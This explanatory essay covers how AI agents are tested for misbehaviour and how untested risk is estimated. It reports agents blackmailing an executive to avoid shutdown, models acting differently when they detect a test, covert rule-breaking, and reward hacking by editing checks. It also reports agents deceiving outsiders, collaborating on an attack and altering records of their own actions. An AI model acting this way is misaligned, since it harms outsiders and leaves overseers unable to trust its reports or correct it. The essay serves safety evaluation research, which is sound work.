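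*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*, a report from Anthropic's fellows programme, describes giving the auditor a second model that wrote more natural messages. This made single messages more realistic, but the full transcripts were no harder to distinguish from real ones. The report attributes this to the harmful nature of the scenarios and the unnatural structure of the conversations.

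### How well models recognise a test

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which were tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives the best results as an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model worked as an agent. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

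Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models. A model reads a transcript and answers K questions about it, such as whether the output is going to a user or to somebody who will score it. Its rating is

P(eval) = (v_1 + v_2 + … + v_K) / K,

where each v is 1 if the answer points to a test and 0 if it points to real use. Questions that work well with one model can work badly with another, so the researchers chose up to five of 20 questions separately for each. On 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones, the 12 models they tried had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each did better than the older ones from the same company.

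The models judge partly by writing style. In a separate experiment, six models each rated real transcripts from all six. All of them rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the least test-like, and which model had written a transcript explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in ratings. The wording of the question also affects the answer. On two sets of work-like test tasks, GPT-5.4 nearly always pointed to a test when asked where the transcripts came from, but almost never when asked about the motive behind them. Because Li and colleagues asked the models outright, they treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly.

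Counting how often models mention a test in their reasoning gives a lower limit on how often they recognise one, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Li and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being tested in up to a third of Apollo Research's runs on scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety document that Anthropic published with the model, describes a rise in such mentions from 20 to 80 per cent during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

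### The blackmail scenario

The best-known contrived scenario comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. A language-model agent manages email at a fictional company, with instructions to pursue a harmless business goal. It learns from the inbox that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down that afternoon. The researchers measured how often the agent threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

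Critics objected that the scenario forced the outcome. The agent had a goal, a deadline, one enemy, one secret and little other information. A model trained on thousands of thrillers can easily tell what is supposed to happen next. Lynch and colleagues had conceded much of this in the study. They had deliberately left few options open, and they acknowledged that placing so many important facts side by side might prompt the model to act on them, as in Chekhov's rule that a gun shown in a play must later go off. They defended the design by saying they wanted to know whether models would choose harm over failure. They knew of no such blackmail in real use.

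The agent could have avoided the failure by doing nothing and letting the company shut it down, so the scenario is feasible in a way that the swerving car was not. But the rates don't predict how often agents would resort to blackmail in real use. The figure of 96 per cent comes from one inbox, which the researchers arranged so that blackmail was the obvious way to avoid shutdown, and nobody knows what share of real inboxes are similar.

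In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or a real situation. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was in a test. This result undermines the objection that models blackmail only because they are playing along with an obvious fiction. It also gives reason to doubt that a low rate of blackmail in an artificial test would carry over to real use.

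The comparison doesn't prove that belief caused the difference, because whatever led the model to treat one run as real may also have led it towards blackmail. To test whether belief is the cause, researchers have to change the belief while holding the situation fixed. Li and colleagues cite several experiments that tried this by altering a model's internal activity directly. In these, weakening or strengthening the internal signs of awareness changed how safely the model behaved.

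### Why a failure rate can be too low or too high

Let a be the share of test runs that the agent treats as tests, and b the share of real situations of the same kind that it mistakes for tests. Let f_T be how often it fails when it thinks it is in a test, and f_R how often it fails otherwise. Then

- measured failure rate = a f_T + (1 − a) f_R;
- real failure rate = b f_T + (1 − b) f_R.

Subtracting the second from the first gives an error of (a − b)(f_T − f_R). If the agent recognises tests more often than it mistakes real use for a test, the sign of the error depends only on whether it behaves better or worse when it thinks it is in a test.

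Suppose the agent that keeps the safety log recognises 80 per cent of tests and mistakes 1 per cent of real situations for tests. Suppose also that it has the failure rates from the blackmail experiment, 6.5 per cent when it thinks it is being tested and 55.1 per cent when it thinks the situation is real. The developer would measure a failure rate of about 16 per cent, but in the same situation in real use the agent would fail about 55 per cent of the time.

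The agent might instead alter the log more readily in tests, because it thinks the customers are imaginary. If it fails 20 per cent of the time when it thinks it is in a test and 5 per cent otherwise, the developer will measure a failure rate of 17 per cent, although the real rate is just over 5 per cent. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it has detected that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Tests of ability have a similar problem, since a model may deliberately underperform or use its knowledge of the test to cheat.

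OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a joint study with Apollo Research in which researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information it should report. In tests, the rate of such actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models often recognised in their reasoning that they were being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this recognition itself made covert actions rarer, so they couldn't rule out that it caused some of the improvement. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, likewise write that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

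Other evidence suggests that many models can recognise a test without changing what they do. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues, who compared how often 25 models complied with requests in different contexts and found a gap of more than 1 per cent in only five. It also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which mentioning a test had little effect on a model's behaviour. For such models f_T and f_R are nearly equal, so the error is close to zero however well they recognise tests. The developer therefore knows from an AUROC of 0.89 that the error could be large, but she has to find out separately whether it is.

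The share b also matters because models sometimes take real people for testers. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave two Claude models the opening messages of real conversations in which users had made harmful requests. Each model mentioned being tested in about 1 per cent of its answers. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate whole transcripts, it confidently labelled some real ones as tests. A model may therefore treat a user in a strange or alarming situation as it would treat a tester, which could be better or worse than usual.

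### Filtering audits for realism

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a filter to make its audits harder to recognise. At each turn, another language model checks whether the auditor's next message is plausible enough. If the message fails, the filter returns it to the auditor for rewriting before the agent sees it. For the safety log, the filter might reject a manager's message saying "nobody will ever check these records", or a file that contradicts one the agent has already opened.

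The filter can't reject everything that looks like a test, because the test needs some of those features. Anthropic distinguishes cues that come from the task, such as unusual authority or conflicting goals, from cues that come from the surroundings, such as an inconsistent reply from a tool. A threat to switch the agent off is rare and suspicious, but the developer can't learn how the agent responds to such a threat without including one. The filter should keep the threat and correct the clumsy writing in the email that contains it. Anthropic says that the boundary between the two kinds of cue isn't always clear and that the filter sometimes rejects too much or too little.

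Its researchers also rewrote the seeds by hand, adding specific names and places, removing statements that nobody was supervising the agent, and moving opportunities for bad behaviour to later in the conversation. They tried the new seeds and the filter on ten models. For Claude models, the rate of recognising a test fell by a median of 21.7 per cent with the new seeds, 37.2 per cent with the filter and 47.3 per cent with both. These are relative falls, so with both changes a model that had mentioned testing in 40 per cent of runs would still do so in about 21 per cent. The researchers aimed to reduce explicit mentions of testing and had no firm evidence of how much unspoken awareness fell.

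Most models misbehaved about as often as before, but several were now less likely to take unprompted initiative, such as a drastic step. The transcripts suggested that this was because the opportunities had become so inconspicuous that some models missed them. If the manager's threat is the two-hundredth message in the inbox, the agent may never open it. Suppose the agent alters the log in 40 per cent of the runs in which it reads the threat. If it reads the threat in only half the runs, the developer will measure 20 per cent, and the agent will seem to have improved. To compare the two versions of the test, she first has to count the runs in which the agent read the threat.

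Kissane and colleagues wanted a measure of realism that didn't depend on what the tested model mentioned. They gave a judge model one audit transcript and one real transcript and asked it to pick out the test. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the wrong one. If the judge couldn't tell audit transcripts from real ones, the rate would be 50 per cent.

They used this measure on coding tasks in which an agent has to fix a program so that it passes a check that no correct program could pass. The user tells the agent not to change the check. An honest agent reports the problem. An agent that changes the check anyway, or fakes a pass some other way, is reward hacking, which means earning the score without doing the task. The auditor normally invents the program, the tools and the agent's instructions, but in the new version it could copy them from a library of real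 ones. The researchers also tried a shutdown scenario to show that the task itself can limit how realistic an audit looks. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, which had often resisted shutdown in the tests by Lynch and colleagues.

| Audit | Real transcripts used for comparison | Realism win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks, everything invented | Coding sessions | 4.6% |
| Impossible coding tasks, with real materials | Coding sessions | 32.8% |
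| Shutdown, with real materials | Coding, harmful and unusual conversations | Near 0% |
| Shutdown, rewritten in more detail | The same mixture | 15.0% |
| Shutdown, rewritten, with real materials | The same mixture | 19.3% |

Real materials helped greatly with an ordinary task but very little with a dramatic one, where the situation itself showed that it was a test. The judge also rated real conversations as less realistic when they contained harmful requests. A developer who rejected every scenario with a low win rate would therefore reject some situations that have really happened. The real transcripts came from narrow collections of 25 to 30, so a win rate depends heavily on which transcripts the tester compares the audit with.

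Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic coding audits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, cheated slightly more, but the margin of error was wide. These results are mildly reassuring about the older, cruder audits. However, a judge could still pick out the improved audits about two times in three, and Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain it is in real use.

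Later work has made the whole audit more like real use. The third version of Petri has an add-on called Dish, which runs the tested model with its real instructions, inside the real software it would be used in. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* combines Dish with repeated rounds of criticism and rewriting, and reports that the realism win rate tripled. Anthropic has also handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will see its results as independent of any AI company. More realistic surroundings don't broaden the choice of seeds, though. If no seed mentions a safety log, even the most realistic audit won't test whether the agent falsifies one.

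### Tests built from real conversations

Testers can also avoid inventing users by starting from real conversations, as Williams, Raymond and Carroll at OpenAI proposed in *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations* (2025). The tester takes a recorded conversation, removes the assistant's last reply and has the new model write another in its place. The request came from a person who wanted an answer, and it keeps the spelling mistakes and irrelevant details that an auditor tends to omit.

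Even these tests contain traces of the older model that wrote the assistant's earlier replies. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine of the final messages in a conversation. However many they replaced, the identity of the original model still explained 8 to 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like the conversation looked. They recommend comparing a model with transcripts from its own family where possible, but a newly built model may not have any.

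OpenAI's 2026 paper *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* develops the idea into a method called Deployment Simulation. It distinguishes testing how a model responds in very unlikely situations from predicting which kinds of misbehaviour will occur after release and how often. The paper claims a significant improvement over ordinary tests only for prediction, and says that stress tests remain crucial for rare risks. Replayed conversations help with prediction because testers don't have to guess what people will request. The tests therefore cover uses that a tester might never think of, in roughly the proportions in which they occurred.

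The proportions still reflect past use. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour and looked for new kinds of misalignment. According to OpenAI, the recorded conversations were with its GPT-5-series Thinking models, and only from ChatGPT users who allow the company to use their data. People who refuse permission may ask for different things. People will also give a more capable model work that nobody gave its predecessor, and an attacker who has found a weakness will send requests that no earlier user had a reason to send.

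Agents that use tools create a further difficulty. Suppose a developer replays last month's accident reports to a new version of her agent. The old version only logged each report, but the new one emails a customer for more details. The records contain no reply because nobody sent that email last month, so a generator has to invent one. The test therefore depends on a generator again in exactly the cases where the new agent behaves differently from the old one.

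Replaying records is a good way to measure common faults but a poor way to rule out rare ones. A failure that happens once in a million conversations may never appear in the replay, but it will happen about ten times a day if customers have ten million conversations a day. The records also can't include events that happened after they were made.

### Agents that reached real systems

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in June that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks or appear to. It gave little weight to demonstrations of misalignment in artificial scenarios, and it knew of no agent outside such scenarios that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Within weeks, two sets of tests went badly wrong on real systems.

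The first was a large trial of hacking skills at OpenAI in early July. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had been given tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the test. They were looking for another way to pass, and most of those METR analyzed were trying to learn from the attack how the scoring worked.

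The second came to light on 28 July at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code, but the maintainer refused it. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

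Both incidents show that agents will deceive or attack outsiders to complete a task, even when nobody suggests doing so. Since July, developers can no longer reasonably dismiss a simulated failure of this kind as something that happens only in stories, at least for capable agents with a hard task and access to the internet.

They also show that a model can know it is in a test and still do real damage. OpenAI's agents reasoned at length about their scorer, so they knew they were being evaluated. METR found that they often recognised the attack as outside their task, and that ethical hesitation very rarely held them back. They expected the scorer to check how they had found their answers, although OpenAI had not set up any such check. Their awareness of the test gave them a motive for the attack. AISI's evidence is less clear, because AISI can't yet say when its agents understood that their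 actions were real, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario. A single value for f_T hides these differences, since an agent may believe both that the task is a test and that the people it deceives are real.

The incidents give little support to the blackmail scenario in particular, in which an agent harms someone to avoid being shut down. Many of OpenAI's agents did nearly the opposite, giving up their own chance of success in experiments that might help the others. METR describes agents that were trying to pass a test, and its findings do not show a plan to gain lasting power. An auditor that draws on familiar stories about AI would be more likely to write a scenario about a lone agent fighting for survival than one about hundreds of agents sharing notes on a marking scheme. Testing one agent at a time would have missed the note-sharing.

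The developer also can't tell from the incidents how often ordinary agents will behave this way. AISI had deliberately given its agents open internet access and switched off the filters that usually block misuse, and it had not told them to leave outsiders alone. The ten runs were nine of the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, or 21 per cent, and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left messages that later agents found and used, so the true rate for Mythos 5 under those conditions is less certain than the range of about 11 to 35 per cent that independent runs would imply. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

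METR's inquiry also had limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They did not examine whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, they found that agents had slightly altered the records of their own actions. They couldn't rule out subtler changes, so a tester can't assume that a transcript is a complete account of what the agent did.

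Impossible tasks can arise by accident, although they look artificial and Kissane and colleagues had to build theirs on purpose. At OpenAI, some tasks turned out to be impossible because it is hard to know in advance whether a given weakness in a program can be exploited. At AISI, a mistake in the instructions for some runs led agents to believe that they couldn't succeed without going beyond the task, although agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions. Ordinary users also set impossible tasks by mistake when they ask for a repair that can't be done or a document that doesn't exist. A developer who removes impossible tasks from her tests as unrealistic will lose the chance to see whether her agent admits that it is stuck.

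## How to report what a realistic search leaves untested

No search tests everything, but a developer can at least tell the people who rely on her results what hers left out. Suppose she draws 300,000 meals at random from her generator and runs the kitchen robot in each, and it never drops a pot. She can then be 95 per cent confident that the robot drops a pot at fewer than one in 100,000 of the meals her generator produces. A buyer will probably take this figure as the chance of an accident at home, but it doesn't cover meals the generator can't produce.

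### Splitting the failure rate

Let e be the off-support share of deployment, which here means the share of real meals outside the generator's range. Let p_in be the robot's failure rate at real meals inside that range, and p_out its failure rate at the rest. Then

total failure rate = (1 − e) × p_in + e × p_out.

Suppose p_in is one in 100,000, e is one in 1,000, and p_out is 20 per cent. The total is 0.999 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.2, or about 2.1 in 10,000. That is 21 times the rate the developer measured, and about 95 per cent of it comes from meals she never tested.

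Even if she improved the robot inside the generator's range until p_in fell to one in a million, the total would fall only from 2.10 to 2.01 in 10,000. Halving e would reduce it to 1.1 in 10,000.

If she knows e but not p_out, she can assume that the robot fails at every off-support meal, which gives a ceiling of about one in 1,000. If she doesn't know e either, she has no ceiling, and she can't just set e to zero. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reviewed methods for generating driving tests and found no automated method that covers the real world completely. SOTIF stands for the safety of the intended functionality, the subject of ISO 21448.

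The measured p_in can also be wrong. It should reflect how often each kind of meal happens in homes, and a generator may produce the right kinds in the wrong proportions. *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric*, by de Gelder, Hof and colleagues, proposes a metric for this sort of problem, which measures how well generated driving scenarios represent real ones. With a language-model agent, p_in may also be wrong because the agent recognised the test. The developer has to estimate p_in from random draws or importance sampling, because a search for failures doesn't give a rate. In *Safety assessment of automated vehicles using real-world driving scenarios*, de Gelder considers such a search ineffective for proving that a driving system is safe, although it is common and intuitive.

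### Estimating the off-support share

To estimate e, the developer needs a log of real meals that she kept out of the generator's training. Suppose 10,000 households each record one meal that they cook without the robot. She searches for the generator's closest reproduction of each meal, and counts the meals whose closest reproduction is still too far off. If there are 10, her estimate of e is 0.1 per cent, and the true share could plausibly be from 0.05 to 0.18 per cent.

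She has to decide what "too far off" means. SelfOracle, one of the automated checks that Riccio and Tonella compared with human judgement, fits a curve to the reproduction errors on its training data and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of ordinary examples would exceed it. If she chose 1 per cent, she would flag about 100 ordinary meals in her log, ten times the number of meals she is looking for. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01 per cent, which would flag about one ordinary meal. But she would also miss more strange kitchens with that threshold, so her estimate of e could be too low.

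The result also depends on the check. On altered pictures of house numbers from one test generator, SelfOracle accepted 99 per cent and the other check 51 per cent, although both had learned from the same photographs. A developer who treated the rejected share as e would get 1 per cent from one and 49 per cent from the other. On the large ImageNet collection, both checks accepted every generated picture, including some that people saw as a jumble of unrelated parts. Riccio and Tonella explain that a network trained on such rich photographs can rebuild almost any image from small features. A powerful video model might rebuild a strange kitchen in the same way, so the developer still needs to find an ordinary prompt that leads to it.

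If she trained the generator on the log itself, this count is useless, because the generator has already learned from those very meals. She can then sort the logged meals into types and count the types that appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the share of future meals that will belong to a type not yet in the log is

(number of types seen once) / (number of meals).

With 40 such types in 10,000 meals, the estimate is 0.4 per cent. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good invented estimators of this kind while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*.

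The formula works because a type with probability p is missing from n independent meals with probability (1 − p)^n. The average share of future meals that belong to missing types is therefore the sum of p(1 − p)^n over all types. The average number of types seen exactly once, divided by n, is the sum of p(1 − p)^(n − 1), which is almost the same. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) compares the bias and error of newer estimators with those of this one. For the developer, 0.4 per cent is probably too high an estimate of e, because her generator may produce some new types by combining familiar features.

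The estimate depends on how finely she divides the types. If she records every distance to the millimetre, every meal is its own type and the estimate is 100 per cent. If her only type is "a meal in a kitchen", the estimate is zero. She should therefore fix the list of types before she counts.

TheChance that the generator fails on none of the n held-out meals is (1 − e)^n, which falls below 5 per cent once e exceeds about 3/n. So if it fails on none of 10,000 meals, she can be 95 per cent confident that e is below 3 in 10,000. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, which also covers logs where the generator fails on one or more meals. To show in this way that e is below one in 100,000, she would need 300,000 recorded meals, as many as she simulated, and recording real meals costs far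 more than simulating them.

All of these calculations assume that the meals are independent. If her 10,000 meals came from only 100 homes, she would have seen only 100 kitchens, so the 3/n bound would be 3 per cent for anything that depends on layout.

### What software testers have learned about the unseen

Software testers have used Good-Turing most thoroughly, in fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares the tester to an ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species are still missing from the sample. In his main example, a species is a path through the program, together with whether the program crashed. He ran a popular fuzzer called AFL on a library that reads image files:

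| Time | Inputs tried | Paths seen once | Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 8 in 10 million |

The fuzzer had found no crashes, so any crash would count as a new species. The last column is therefore also an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes a crash, which Böhme calls the residual risk. At 12 hours, he expected a new path about every minute and a half, and at 24 hours about every 15 minutes, so a tester could reasonably stop after a day.

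A single input often reaches many new pieces of a program, which can make the estimate far too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an invented example in which the hundredth run enters a long, unexplored section and the number of pieces seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one piece seen only once. There are three such runs in the 100, so the estimate is 3 per cent. The developer could have the same problem if she gave each meal several labels. If all 40 of the labels she had seen only once came from 12 unusual meals, she should report 0.12 per cent rather than 0.4 per cent.

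The opposite error, underestimating the risk, is more dangerous. Many fuzzers build new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, so their chance of finding a particular error rises as they go. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that estimators designed for purely random testing substantially underestimate the true risk for such fuzzers. One estimator meant for these fuzzers still gave figures at least 100 times too low on all eight programs that Lee and Böhme tried. The kitchen archive search also builds new scenarios from stored ones, so the developer should apply Good-Turing to her log of ordinary meals, which didn't come from a search for failures, and not to the scenarios her search produced.

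She also can't use residual risk to learn about kitchens that her generator can't produce. Böhme notes that his statistical claims hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can generate. If she applied his method to random draws from her generator, a very low residual risk would mean that she had nearly exhausted the generator, but e would not change.

### When deployment stops resembling the log

All three estimates of e assume that deployment will continue as logged. That assumption may fail even if nobody means any harm. The households recorded meals that they cooked themselves, and people with a robot to help may leave the water in the pot more often. The maker may also start selling in a region with larger kitchens. In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, Koopman (2025) questions a standard definition of a safety case (the structured argument that a system is safe) because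 it refers to "a given operating environment", while real environments change and nobody can define them completely. The developer can state a range of possible shifts and recalculate the total for each resulting value of e. If e rose to 1 per cent and p_out stayed at 20 per cent, the robot would drop a pot at about one meal in 500.

The assumption fails altogether when there is an adversary. A tenant who wants compensation can make e as high as he likes in his own home, and he will choose the off-support scenario in which the robot does worst. She can't predict how often he will do this from the other 9,999 households in the log.

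*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) offers a partial answer from software testing. It suggests using Good-Turing to estimate the chance that an attacker finds a vulnerability the assessor missed, if the attacker has no more resources and no better fuzzer than the assessor. A security certificate could then state that condition. But the tenant can find a failure by looking at his own kitchen or hearing about the trick from someone else, rather than by drawing kitchens from the developer's generator. For attackers, then, the developer does better to report how much effort it took to find each failure and how much it takes to repeat it, and leave the rate blank.

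### What other industries measure

Driving researchers have asked for years whether their recordings cover enough scenarios. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) treat this as a coupon collector's problem, the puzzle of how many packets of cereal someone must buy to get every card in a set. With 50 equally common types of scenario, a tester needs about 225 recordings on average to see them all. If one type occurs only once in 10,000 recordings, finding that type alone takes 10,000 recordings on average.

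*Have we collected enough traffic data?* (2020), by the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes completeness indicators in its scenario database, StreetWise. In *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues had earlier presented a method for measuring how complete a set of field data is. They planned to use it on recordings from Singapore, where the authorities were developing a procedure for approving driverless cars. Celin's thesis, also written within StreetWise, uses biologists' species estimators to work out how many classes of scenario there might be.

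A more recent experiment shows how much a coverage figure depends on how coverage is defined. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) extracted over 200,000 scenarios from drone recordings of German motorways. They sorted the scenarios into ten categories, such as a car cutting in, and attached 18 tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left". Coverage of the tags was 100 per cent, because every tag appeared in at least ten scenarios of every category. Coverage of the recorded moments was only about 75 per cent, because nothing in the ten categories was happening during the other quarter. Adding the category "no vehicle ahead" would have raised the second figure to 100 per cent. The researchers warn that very general categories, such as "driving on a motorway", can produce a perfect score while missing important events.

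These measures compare the scenarios with the recordings, or with the conditions for which engineers designed the car. The car may meet different conditions, and de Gelder and his co-authors leave measuring that gap to future research. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes labelling each segment of a fleet's logs by driving behaviour and conditions, then calculating coverage across the whole log. That would come closer to e, but it is also future work.

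To deal with change after release, UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains these as measurements from real use that developers compare with a threshold. Each indicator is tied to a claim in the safety case, and crossing the threshold undermines that claim. For example, the developer might claim that e is no more than one in 1,000 and check a new sample of 10,000 meals every month. If the claim is true, she should expect at most about ten off-support meals per sample, and 19 or more would occur in less than one check in 100, so 19 is a sensible threshold. She has to choose such numbers herself, because the standard sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk.

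DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, helped develop a way to measure p_in when failures are rare. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes three steps: find the region where failures are likely, test it heavily, and certify the failure rate. The tester first trains a statistical model to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, then draws a share α of the test runs from the dangerous region and the rest from normal operation. Importance weights correct for this bias, and because some runs always come from normal operation, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α).

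Dietrich and colleagues derive the resulting upper bound on the failure rate and test it in simulations of a car braking behind another and of a drone. In both cases it was tighter than the bound from ordinary sampling. But at 95 per cent confidence with α at one half, the bound can't fall below about 17/N for N runs, so certifying a rate of one in 100,000 takes at least 1.7 million simulations. The bound also assumes that normal operation stays within the set of conditions under test. DNV acknowledges that the guarantee depends on having the right distribution for normal operation and a faithful simulator, but argues that a guarantee with explicit assumptions is still valuable because people can examine and challenge those assumptions.

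The remaining measure describes the tests themselves. Riccio and Tonella's validity ratio is the share of generated inputs that people, or an automated check, consider valid. Here is how the measures compare:

| Measure | What it measures | Who uses it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual risk | Chance that the next test input shows new behaviour | Software testers deciding when to stop | Inputs the fuzzer can't generate |
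| Completeness and coverage | How much of the recordings or intended conditions the scenarios include | TNO, for its driving database | Conditions outside the recordings and the design |
| Safety performance indicators | Whether a claim still holds in use | Developers following UL 4600 | Claims that nobody wrote down |
| Find, target, certify | Upper bound on the failure rate in normal operation | DNV and university researchers, so far in simulation | Scenarios outside the assumed distribution |
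| Validity ratio | Share of generated tests that make sense | Researchers comparing test generators | Whether a valid test could happen |

None of these gives e directly. The developer can estimate it with their methods, but she has to put the pieces together.

### Plotting failures against realism

Even a good estimate of e won't tell her how far outside the records the trouble begins. She can find out by repeating the test with the demand for realism set at several levels and plotting the failure rate at each, as the adjustable setting in SAGE would let her do for traffic. Suppose two robots give these results, with the same number of random valid scenarios at each level:

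| Longest distance from stove to sink | Robot A: drops per 10,000 | Robot B: drops per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 metres, as in the records | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 metres | 140 | 0 |
| 4 metres | 900 | 0 |
| 10 metres | 2,400 | 2,400 |

A realistic search finds no failures in either robot, and an unrestricted search finds many in both. Only searches at the levels in between show that robot A is unsafe in a kitchen slightly larger than those in the records, while robot B has a wide safety margin. The plot also makes it harder for a developer to pick a convenient level. For example, SaFeR's collision rate depended heavily on the level its developers chose.

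She should remove invalid scenarios before calculating the rates and report the validity ratio at each level. Otherwise the curve could rise just because the generator produces more invalid scenarios. It also helps to measure realism in units a buyer understands, such as metres. A generator's own probabilities are a poor scale because they can be high for unfamiliar kitchens.

### Listing off-support failures separately

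The plot shows how often the robot fails in strange kitchens, but not whether anything could produce those kitchens. For that, the developer needs to list the off-support failures she found, separately from the failure rate because she has no frequencies for them. For each failure, she records its validity, its feasibility, how severe the harm would be, and the route by which it could occur. The route might be an ordinary change such as a larger kitchen, a new type of customer, or someone who would gain from causing the accident. If she can't think of a route, she writes "none known" and keeps the failure on the list, because a route may appear later.

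The developer should group the failures by cause, since forty dropped pots may come from only a few weaknesses. Her list will never be complete. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if there are very many kinds of rare trigger, finding enough of them may be too expensive. Suppose e is 0.1 per cent because of 1,000 different oddities, each of which occurs at one meal in a million. If she finds ten and adds them to her generator, e falls only to 0.099 per cent, so she needs both the list and an estimate of e.

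### An example for the kitchen robot

The form below does not come from any standard, and all its numbers are invented. "Published" marks entries for which testers have published a method. "Assembled" marks entries that combine such methods in a new way or have no published model cited here.

| Item | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | No pot falls while it holds hot liquid | Published |
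| Generator's range | Learned from a million recorded meals, with no stove more than 2 metres from the sink | Assembled |
| Failure rate inside the range | No drops in 300,000 random draws, so below 1 in 100,000 | Published |
| Off-support share, e | Generator failed to reproduce 10 of 10,000 held-out meals: 0.1% (0.05 to 0.18%) | Assembled |
| Types missing from the log | 40 types seen once in 10,000 meals: 0.4% of future meals | Published for software |
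| Failure rate outside the range | 2 drops in 10 meals rebuilt by hand in the simulator: 20% (3 to 56%) | Assembled |
| Total failure rate | About 2 in 10,000. If the robot fails at every off-support meal, 1 to 2 in 1,000 | Assembled |
| Unrestricted search | 40 drops, of which 26 in valid scenarios: validity ratio 65% | Published |
| Assumptions | Households cook as they did in the log, the simulator gets the weight of the pot right, and nobody is trying to cause an accident | Published |
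| Alarm after release | 19 or more off-support meals in a monthly sample of 10,000 | Published for driving, threshold assembled |

The share of future meals missing from the log is higher than e because the generator learned from other recordings too, and can produce some types that these 10,000 households never showed. The forty failures go on their own list, which is assembled, although testers have published ways to check validity and feasibility:

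| Cause | Drops | Valid | Avoidable | Worst harm | Route to occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pot, stove more than 2.5 metres away | 11 | Yes | Yes, by putting the pot down | Severe scald | Larger kitchens, or someone who moves the pot stand |
| Steam covers the camera | 4 | Yes | Yes, by waiting | Scald | Cooking without a lid |
| Person pulls the handle during the lift | 2 | Yes | Yes, by lowering the pot | Severe scald | Sale to care homes |
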